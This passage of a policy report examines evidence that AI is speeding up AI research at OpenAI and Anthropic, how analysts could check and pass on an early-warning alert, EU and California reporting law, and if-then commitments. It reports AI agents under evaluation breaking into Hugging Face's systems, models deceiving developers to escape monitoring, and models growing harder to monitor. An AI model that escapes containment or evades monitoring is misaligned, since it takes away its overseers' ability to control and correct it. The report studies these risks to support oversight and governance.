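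With so few points, the ratio depends heavily on where the bend falls. If the old trend and the latest loss stay the same, moving the bend two months earlier lowers the ratio from seven to six, and moving it two months later raises it to nearly nine. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit. The loss almost certainly began to fall faster, but the figure of seven deserves little weight.

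A better base model should usually lead to a better finished model, but METR found no matching early-2026 break in either the Epoch index or its own capability index. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, which provides data from a second company for comparison.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Fell four to ten times as fast from early 2026 | Also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly |
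| Capability index | Sped up in 2024 | Sped up in late 2025, about 1.9-fold |

Only the shapes of the two loss curves are comparable, not their levels. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, meaning the text they write while working through a problem. Both indexes let models write at length, so scores can rise while loss barely moves, or loss can fall while scores barely move. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than reports.

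### AI as the cause

METR's preferred explanation, at least for the recent months, is that AI is doing much of the work of improving AI. Brinsa reports an example from one researcher, who said Anthropic staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take two days, but now try far more with AI's help. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

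A twelvefold gain for each researcher and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Capability grows through better methods and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate *g*ᶜ, the rate of improvement in methods *g*ᵐ must more than double for the total to double:

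$$\frac{g_m^{\text{new}}}{g_m}=\frac{2(g_m+g_c)-g_c}{g_m}=2+\frac{g_c}{g_m}$$

If compute had been contributing as much as methods, methods must now improve three times as fast as before. If it had been contributing half as much, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in methods, or four to nine times. With the slightly higher weight on labour in Greenblatt's model, it would be about 3.5 to 7.4 times. Cotra settles on a labour gain of about ten times because ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

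That is close to the staff's twelve, but the match proves little. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can show only that the explanation is coherent.

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform* on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's figures are evidence against AI having doubled the pace at Anthropic. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so it should be seeing a large gain too. OpenAI researchers' use of AI, measured in text processed, had grown about tenfold since July, and a naive reading of the code each contributor changed would suggest an eightfold gain in productivity. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

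If researchers had spare chips but the number of experiments stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against the AI explanation. But if chips were already limiting the number of experiments, AI could help researchers choose better ones without letting them run more. A company would therefore need to measure how much each experiment improves its models, by comparing similar projects done with and without its newest model. A clear advantage for the AI-assisted projects would support the explanation, and a small one would refute it.

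### Two years of work arriving at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break in OpenAI's loss needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model nicknamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research progress coming to fruition together. That is almost exactly where the fitted line bends. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, by gw's estimate, and outsiders usually put a very large training run at three or four months. OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research and then run a few overlapping scale-ups on chips it had not been using for this purpose.

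gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis, the explanation others have to beat. The strongest support comes from the old trend itself. If OpenAI was stuck for two years, its loss fell unusually slowly during that time, and a rate of 0.022 a year is a poor baseline. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, and METR thinks this may explain part of why the later acceleration looks weaker there.

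Knowing each model's pretraining compute would do much to show which explanation is right. If gw is right, compute should jump in 2026, and most of the techniques in the new models should have worked in small experiments as early as 2024 or 2025. The loss should also return to a gentler slope once the backlog of techniques is used up. If AI caused the break, many of the techniques should be recent, and the loss should be lower than the extra compute and older research can explain.

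This account fits Anthropic less well, because METR checked the growth of its training compute and found no acceleration. But other kinds of human effort could still matter. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

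### Reinforcement learning or a larger model

In the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the user nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by instead comparing when each company's scores sped up. OpenAI's began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. If AI had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best scores in the industry should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because they were still too weak, and nostalgebraist asks why they should be credited for Anthropic's.

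On this view, large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. The gain would also be temporary. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute gets fifty times as much reinforcement learning compute without buying more chips, but after that it can at most double the share. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, therefore predicts that growth in METR's task lengths will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute.

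The timing doesn't fit perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, well inside METR's baseline period, and scored over ten points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same pretraining loss. So before its trend broke, Anthropic was already getting large gains from training done after pretraining. Reinforcement learning also cannot explain OpenAI's loss figures, since OpenAI measured them before that stage. The 2024 break is a shaky precedent because, as Epoch AI notes, companies changed several things within a few months, including how much computing power their models used to answer a question.

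To test this explanation, an analyst would need to know how much compute each model used for reinforcement learning and how it scored before and after that stage. If the explanation is right, larger gains should go with more compute, and the trend should slow again as reinforcement learning's share of compute levels off. A second doubling of Anthropic's pace while that share held steady would be strong evidence against it.

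A larger family of models could produce a similar pattern. dprkay redrew METR's graph assuming that Mythos belongs to a larger family than Anthropic's earlier Opus models. A jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fitted the points well. dprkay suspects that AI-assisted acceleration was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and only recently reached about 2 times.

A one-time jump in scores and a faster trend are hard to tell apart for the first several months. METR's new trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15, and the gap widens by 14 points a year. A model family that scored five points higher would put Anthropic five points above the old line at once, while a faster trend would take about four months to do the same. The two explanations would differ by more than four points, twice the 2-point error assumed earlier for a single score, only after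 about eight months.

The scores of the unreleased models that Anthropic disclosed in December rose by 10.5 points between August and November, compared with about seven on the new trend, so a single step at Mythos cannot fully explain the acceleration. However, those models may also have been getting larger. Each model's size and training compute would show whether they were, as would a comparison within one model family. dprkay compared the public Opus models and found their scores rising by almost 35 points a year, fast enough to soon overtake the Mythos line. A plausible reason is that Anthropic trains Opus models on the output of Mythos, so they are partly catching up.

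METR's finding about compute doesn't fully rule out the larger-model explanation. As dprkay observes, long-run compute growth could have stayed the same if Mythos was on trend and the Opus models around it used much less.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic has its own alarm level for this situation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as negative, and overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

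The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July 2026 includes a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, two conditions must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

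The conditions commit Anthropic to a test of pace and cause, but do not themselves require it to pause training or delay a release. METR calls this an early-warning threshold, meaning that a company can cross it while the danger is still small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

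In August, Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, though not yet a twofold one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

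In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded the same week that it already had. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. She based her conclusion on METR's finding of a pace of about two and its view that AI was probably the main reason that pace was continuing.

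Her reading of the second condition is strong, because "plausibly" is a low bar and an 80% guess meets it. The first condition is a much closer call. Anthropic must compare its pace with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI's influence, and METR warned that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an earlier period was faster, the ratio would be lower. But the condition also covers progress that Anthropic only expects, so the company could reach the threshold before its measurements show the required pace.

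An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle such a dispute. A policy that sets a numerical threshold should also state how sure the company must be that it has crossed it. If Anthropic had promised to declare the threshold crossed once the chance reached 25%, its own private report would probably have sufficed in August. If it had required 90%, METR's evidence would still have been too weak in November.

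### What would have told the causes apart

Analysts detected a change at both companies but did not establish its cause, and the right response depends on the cause. If AI is speeding up research, each new internal model may shorten the time until the next one. Delaying a public release would do little to slow this, so limits and checks on internal use matter more. A backlog of human research is more likely to produce a burst of progress and then a slower period, when evaluators could catch up. A gain from reinforcement learning calls for closer testing after that stage, where pretraining loss is not informative. If a larger model family explains the jump, its models need testing and protection first.

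Faster progress would be some cause for concern even if AI did not cause it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) points out that anyone who doubts AI's role must still explain the increase. Unless hiring or experimental compute also grew much more quickly, the same research effort must be producing more than it used to, which would make a later acceleration by AI more powerful.

Seven measurements would have separated the explanations sooner:

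| Measurement | How it would help |
|---|---|
| Compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, for every model including unreleased ones | Shows a delayed scale-up, a larger model or a rising share of reinforcement learning |
| Loss of a small model retrained each quarter with the latest methods and the same compute | Isolates better methods from greater scale |
| Dates when important techniques first worked | Distinguishes old research from recent discoveries |
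| Test scores before and after reinforcement learning on the same base model | Shows how much each stage contributed |
| Dates when strong internal models reached the staff | Shows whether faster progress followed their use |
| Number of researchers, and experiments and compute for each | Separates hiring from gains in productivity |
| Results of similar projects assigned at random to teams with and without the newest model | Measures AI's contribution directly |

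The random comparison would be the most convincing but probably the least popular, because a company would have to hold back some of its own projects. It would also measure only how much faster projects went, not how much they improved the final model. The retrained small model is cheaper, but it could miss an important advance because some methods work only at large scale.

Companies already hold most of the other records. METR saw several of them, including training compute by domain and the dates when models became available internally, but could not publish everything it learned. To make these records useful for early warning, companies should collect them the same way every quarter and show them to an outside evaluator before anyone raises an alarm. The evaluator would then have a baseline for each possible cause and would not need eleven weeks to assemble one.

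## Checking an alert and passing it to those who can act

METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic without determining what had caused its acceleration. An analyst who has just received an alert may have only a month before a model goes on sale, so the order of the checks matters. Checks that the developer can't notice should come first, because a developer that knows it is suspected can change what later checks find.

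### From signal to notification

| Step | Likely time | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log the signal | Under an hour | Nothing |
| 2. Find a second source of a different kind | 1–7 days | Nothing from satellite images; possibly the test questions, if analysts use its own service |
| 3. Ask the developer | 2 days to several weeks | That somebody has noticed, and roughly what |
| 4. Send in evaluators or inspectors | 1–2 weeks for one capability, up to 11 weeks for causes | Which tests they use and what they suspect |
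| 5. Grade the confidence | 1–2 days | Nothing, unless the grade leaks |
| 6. Notify | The same day | Depends on who receives the message |

METR's work supplies the times for evaluators. The others are rough estimates, since nobody appears to have published timings for the whole procedure.

Before anyone investigates a signal, analysts log the reading, the baseline, the alarm level and the time. They should also save the raw data, because a web page can disappear once its owner learns that outsiders are reading it. Without a dated record, analysts could later convince themselves that the signal was stronger or weaker than it really was, and nobody could count the false alarms.

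The second source should be of a different kind, because two capability tests can share the same error. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) list 12 traces that AI systems leave outside the companies that build them, including procurement records, public code repositories, conversations that users post online, and traffic to the few cloud companies that run the strongest models. They chose the traces to detect AI systems escaping human control, but a sudden rise in procurement could also support an alert about compute. Company announcements are weaker support. One practitioner interviewed for the paper thought dramatic stories about AI behaviour may serve investor relations as much as they describe reality.

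Asking the developer is the quickest way to find an innocent explanation, but the developer has a reason to offer one either way. Suppose an alert has a 27% chance of being right, or odds of 18 to 49. A developer would give a plausible explanation in 90% of false alarms, and perhaps in 60% of real cases too. Hearing one changes the odds to

$$\frac{18}{49}\times\frac{0.6}{0.9}\approx 0.24$$

which is still a 20% chance of danger. If the developer instead hands over records that it could produce in 90% of false alarms but only 10% of real cases, the chance falls to about 4%. Analysts should therefore ask for records, such as job logs or test transcripts, and first ask the developer to preserve them.

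Asking the developer about an alert also reveals what outsiders can observe. If an analyst asks why research compute rose in March, the developer learns that outsiders can see its research compute. A broader question reveals less, but the developer can more easily answer it vaguely.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The European Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The exchange was slow. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation on 14 October, and in late November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described a request for additional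 information. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

If the answers don't settle the matter, somebody has to examine the model. The value of that examination depends on access. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes counting expert testing time as

$$\text{CRTH}=\sum_i h_i\,\iota_i\,\alpha_i$$

where *h* is the hours that evaluator *i* spends, *ι* is how independent the evaluator is, and *α* is the level of access. Full access to the model's internals counts as 1, permission to fine-tune it as 0.7, and ordinary use through the developer's service as 0.2. Five fully independent evaluators working for two weeks put in about 400 hours, which count as 400 with full access but only 80 with ordinary use. Mehta calls the weights placeholders. They still correct a common mistake, which is to treat two weeks of outside testing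 as equally reassuring whatever the testers could see.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If the office received an alert today, it could use these powers but would have no settled method for the evaluation. It is still working one out, and in November it invited specialists to a workshop on embedded evaluations, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

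Analysts need to grade their confidence that a model has really improved separately from their confidence that the improvement includes a dangerous skill. They might be 90% sure of the first but only 40% sure of the second, and a single grade of "medium" would hide the difference. Bollinger and colleagues recommend a method from intelligence work called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list every explanation, mark the evidence that contradicts each, and keep the one with the least evidence against it. This guards against collecting facts that fit a favourite theory but fit others equally well. For example, a rise in test scores is as consistent with leaked questions as with a real advance.

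The six steps take about 11 days at their fastest, but at their slowest they would take several times longer than a 30-day lead time. An analyst who waits until the end to notify anyone is relying on the developer to cooperate. It is safer to send a short notice, marked as unconfirmed, after the second step to a few people who can prepare quietly. It also helps to start arranging evaluators while the developer is still drafting its answer.

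### Finders, coordinators and defenders

The notice needs somewhere to go. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy organisation, proposed a system with three roles. FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* defines them as follows:

- **Finders** discover a dangerous capability. They may be company staff, government testers, contracted evaluators or independent researchers.
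- **Coordinators** collect the reports, judge which are serious and send them on.
- **Defenders** reduce the danger. They include government agencies and AI companies, and a longer version of the proposal adds cloud providers and firms that make synthetic DNA.

The system is based partly on how security researchers disclose software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, sometimes through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Everyone keeps the details private while the maker prepares a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days.

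Unlike a software maker, which can close a flaw with an update, an AI developer can restrict only its own model, and a competitor may train another with the same capability. Defenders must therefore also strengthen the likely targets, such as hospitals and power companies, and that work can take far longer than 90 days. An AI company may also hope to sell the capability, whereas a software company wants the flaw gone.

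The longer version of *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) follows an imaginary report from start to finish. Partway through a training run, a company finds that its model can discover and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure on its own. The company tells the government coordinator, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead agency for this kind of threat. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and restricts its use.

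Federal agencies then work with the company to use the model to find weak points in the country's infrastructure and repair them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but the attack has little effect.

The scenario ends well only because conditions are favourable at every stage. The company reports willingly, the agency can evaluate an advanced model, and the rival takes a year to catch up. O'Brien and colleagues themselves found that the United States lacked many of these conditions. Good evaluations were scarce, companies had reasons not to report, agencies shared information poorly, and no one was clearly responsible for newer dangers such as deception by AI systems.

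FAS wanted to give the coordinating job to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls. It estimated a budget of $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 each. A thousand reports a year is about four every working day, far more than the five or six alerts a year that 20 closely watched AI programmes might produce at a 2% base rate. The number is higher because FAS would have companies submit their evaluation results in general, so most of the coordinator's work would be sorting through routine results to find the few that matter.

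BIS seemed a natural choice for coordinator because it already received reports under President Biden's executive order. That order has since been revoked, and a coordinator whose authority rests on an executive order can lose that authority as soon as the order is revoked. Mehta says neither BIS nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, has a mandate to require incident reports. The government has also redirected CAISI towards standards and innovation.

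Mehta adapts the FAS system to the models that companies use internally, and suggests a score to help the coordinator sort reports:

$$\text{ECAR}=C\times A\times R$$

*C* is the model's effective compute. *A* is how independently the model can act and *R* is how many outside systems and people it can affect, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, an *A* of 0.8 and an *R* of 0.01 scores 8 × 10²³. If someone connects it to outside systems and *R* rises to 0.5, the score becomes 50 times as high.

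*R* is the weak point, because a coordinator would give a low value to a model confined to a test environment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time. Mehta sets a minimum *R* for highly capable models and wants a new score whenever a model's reach changes, but a coordinator can't update the score for an escape that nobody has noticed. Reports about strong models should therefore get attention even when the developer says the models are isolated.

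### What the law provides

In late 2026, neither the EU nor California required a developer to report simply because a model had improved faster than expected. The available channels mostly cover harm that has already happened.

| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Known use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert, EU AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | None in Article 90 | AI Office | None in the Commission's November account of the panel's work |
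| Serious-incident report, EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Commission questioned two companies about incidents |
| Critical-incident report, California SB 53 | Mainly incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | The state decided that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify |
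| Internal-use summary, SB 53 | The developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | The law keeps the summaries out of public records |
| Whistleblower report | A breach of the law, or in California a serious danger from catastrophic risk | None | Authorities, or the employer's internal channel | No confirmed case concerning a jump in capability |

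The qualified alert comes closest to early warning because the panel can issue one before harm occurs. The panel must give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission may then request information or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to act.

The panel was also appointed late. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on qualified alerts for a year, until it gained its full investigative powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. But the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the 60 experts only on 1 June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months nobody could send the Commission a qualified alert.

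Since then the panel has worked mainly as an adviser. It helped write the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Commission could send without a formal alert. That may be a sensible use of experts who have no direct access to the companies' models, but it leaves the alert process untested, including how much evidence the panel would need before issuing an alert.

Serious-incident reports have firmer deadlines, at least for companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The Commission has asked for a list of every breach of containment, which suggests that existing reports had not given it a complete one. Euronews also questions whether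 the law applies to models that escape from testing. Mehta likewise thinks that tools a company never intends to sell fall largely outside any formal regime.

California's law has a more visible gap. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). If an early-warning law excludes an actual escape because nobody was hurt, regulators will learn little from near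 misses.

The internal-use summaries could fill part of the gap, since they cover models that nobody outside the company can test. But they are due only every three months, unless the developer chooses a different interval, and three months is a long time when scores are rising by 29 points a year. A jump the day after one summary could go unreported until the next. Amending the law to require an extra summary after any unexpected result would add little work for companies.

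New York and Illinois have followed California with their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) stress that California's early decisions, including how to sort incident reports, will shape its risk management for years. The state also needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

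Whistleblowers are the only channel that works when a company hides a jump in compute or capability. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for the law's special whistleblower protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that most of the company's chips have moved to a secret training run probably doesn't qualify. California's general employment law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but a secret training run may not be illegal.

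The EU has a similar limit. Since August 2026, its whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has run an anonymous online reporting channel since November 2025. In both the EU and the US, a worker who reports a lawful but dangerous advance has less protection than one who reports a paperwork breach.

### Checking another country's answer

A government can compel a domestic company to open its records. To check an alert about a foreign programme, it needs that country's agreement and equipment that both sides trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes four methods of verification: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, checks built into hardware, and protection for whistleblowers.

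| Question after an alert | Possible means | What would remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are at the site? | Inspection, tracking of chips, location checks | Chips rented in another country |
| Are they training a model or serving customers? | Tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors | Exactly what the chips are computing |
| How well does a model score? | A jointly reviewed test on protected hardware | Whether this is the strongest model, and whether it is trying |
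| Did the developer follow its safety procedure? | Audits and protected records | Whether the procedure was good enough |
| What is the model inclined to do? | No reliable method yet | Almost everything |

The third row is the most useful after a capability alert. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, lets one side supply a model and the other a test. Both sides can inspect the code, and neither learns anything about the other's secrets except the final score. The Board doubts that this would withstand every attack a state could mount. Even a secure system would not prevent a country from submitting last year's model instead of its newest one.

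Power meters and network monitors avoid that problem because they measure the whole site. They report how much energy each chip uses and how chips communicate, which could expose a large training run in a centre whose operator claims to serve customers. The network taps that Cankaya examined are a later version of this idea. None of these devices would detect a better training method that needs no extra compute.

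Hardware checks between states also pose a timing problem, because nobody can install the equipment in the days after an alert. Experts consulted by the Board disagreed about whether such checks are feasible at all. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Until the equipment is in place, either government could ask a question through the US–China incident channel, but the answer would be only as reliable as the government giving it.

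### Duties, secrecy and the number of coordinators

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about a dangerous result, because reporting it may expose trade secrets, invite regulation or delay a product. Voluntary reporting therefore misses the companies that most need watching. FAS proposed requiring reports from developers of large models and inviting voluntary reports from everyone else. It suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which officials could later lower, for example to 10²⁵.

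O'Brien and colleagues warn that if a law requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities defines them vaguely, companies will report everything to avoid liability and overwhelm the coordinator. They cite the US hotline for child-abuse material as an example of such problems. A short list of measurable triggers would work better, such as a score five points above a registered baseline or a failed containment test. Researchers who report voluntarily need legal protection more than they need a detailed form.

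Deciding whether to publish an alert is harder. O'Brien and colleagues favour early private reports, because announcing that a model can break into power stations tells attackers what to look for. But recipients can easily ignore a secret warning, and outsiders can't correct it if it is wrong. One compromise is to follow the software practice of keeping a flaw secret for a fixed period. After 90 days, the coordinator could publish the fact of an alert and its confidence grade but withhold the method. It would have to justify any extension. Alerts purely about pace, such as a jump in an index score, give attackers little to exploit, so there is much less reason to delay publishing them.

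FAS proposes one place to send reports and separate working groups for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. One coordinator can notice that three companies have reported the same odd result, which three separate offices might each dismiss. But a single office is a single point of failure, as BIS shows. To address this, Mehta proposes one coordinator for each jurisdiction, all using the same report format. FAS also allows for an independent coordinator at an organisation such as MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

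Without a common format, duplicate reporting will grow. After one incident, a developer could have to report to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, each with its own definitions and deadlines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. For now, copying every serious alert to a second coordinator would be an easy safeguard in case one office loses staff or becomes unwilling to act.

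### Should the watchers also respond?

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that would watch advanced AI systems, spot departures from authorised behaviour and tell others before the situation becomes irreversible. It would not regulate companies or manage emergencies. They argue that response requires different people and powers from detection, and that combining the two "risks building a structure that does neither well".

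Incentives support their case. An agency that has to order a costly delay whenever it raises an alert may become slow to raise one, while an agency whose budget grows with each intervention may become quick to do so. Companies may also speak more freely to a body that can't punish them, which FAS counts as an advantage of having a testing institute coordinate.

Separating monitoring from enforcement weakens the monitor's access to data. Bollinger and colleagues admit that a body without binding powers could not obtain the most revealing data, such as cloud providers' logs and companies' internal records, and they doubt that providers will share these voluntarily. The AI Office can at least demand answers because it also enforces the law. A separate monitor must also pass its findings to another body, and Mehta observes that finding a risk is not the same as acting on it.

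These objections count against a monitoring body that has no right to data and that no one is obliged to listen to. They aren't reasons to have the same officials judge the evidence and choose the response. A regulator could compel companies to supply records to a separate team of analysts, who would grade each alert without deciding what to do about it. The regulator would then have to reply in writing within, say, three days, even if it planned to do nothing.

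## Deciding in advance what an alert will set off

A regulator can respond to an alert within three days only if it already knows what it could order. In the invented case, four days after the analysts' notice, the developer delayed the release because it had agreed to that step the year before. If the two sides had only then started negotiating who could delay the release, for how long and on what evidence, the model might well have gone on sale before they agreed.

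Arguments over whether a developer has crossed a threshold also take time. METR's estimate for Anthropic left room for honest disagreement about whether the company had met its threshold of twice the old pace. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such disputes to climate negotiations, where disagreement about thresholds has blocked joint action.

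People also interpret bad news more favorably once they know what they stand to lose from it. A product team three weeks from a launch will search hard for leaked test questions that could explain an alarming score, and will often find a few. In an essay dated 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier.

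### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment names a sign of danger and the step that will follow it. For the invented case, a usable one might read:

1. If a model scores five points above the registered baseline, the developer tells the coordinator the same day.
2. Analysts have 11 days to look for errors. If they can't settle the matter by then, the score stands.
3. The head of security, or a named deputy, then has 24 hours to cut the number of employees who can copy the model, and management delays the release by six weeks.
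4. The delay ends early if outside evaluators find no dangerous skill. After six weeks it ends anyway, unless the coordinator gives written reasons to extend it.

The second line does most to prevent stalling. Without it, a developer gains a day of sales for every day it prolongs the argument.

The main attraction of committing in advance is that nobody has to predict when a danger will arrive. Mengesha and colleagues describe the tests as tripwires and add that a commitment settles who will act, and how, before the event. A fair rule is also easier for a company to accept when it doesn't yet know which product the rule will delay.

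The same paper gives many of the arguments against committing in advance. Developers' published thresholds differ substantially, outsiders can't reliably confirm that a company has crossed one, and companies tend to abandon voluntary restraint under commercial pressure when nobody enforces it. A commitment also covers only the dangers its writers anticipated.

Anthropic's policy shows how such a promise can lapse. Its 2023 version committed the company to halt under certain conditions. According to Mehta, version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. One defense of the change is that a careful developer that stops alone while its rivals continue loses influence and at most slightly delays the danger. But people who had relied on Anthropic to stop were left with only its promise to explain itself.

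A developer could instead promise to pause if named competitors do the same. That would remove most of the competitive loss, provided each company could verify that the others had paused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) goes partway toward this by asking companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress. He accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

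*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This if-then commitment has no measurable condition, so outsiders could never show that the company had broken it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal.

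### A ladder of measures

A plan should include several measures, because less burdensome ones require less evidence. The times below are rough estimates, since no developer or government appears to have published tested figures.

| Measure | Who can order it | How fast | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The developer's safety team | Hours to days | Return to normal checks |
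| Tighter security | The developer's head of security | Hours to withdraw access; months for new hardware | Restore access |
| Warning defenders | The developer or the coordinator | The same day, for a small group | Send a correction, though nobody can unlearn the details |
| Delayed release | The developer's management; in the EU, also the European Commission | The same day for a company; weeks or months for a regulator | Release the model; some lost sales never return |
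| Limit on research compute | A developer for itself; a government for the industry, if a law allows it | Days for a company; months or years for a new law | Give the chips back to research in stages |
| Pause in training | A developer for itself; a government with suitable legal powers | The same afternoon for one run; much longer for an industry | Resume from the last saved copy of the model |

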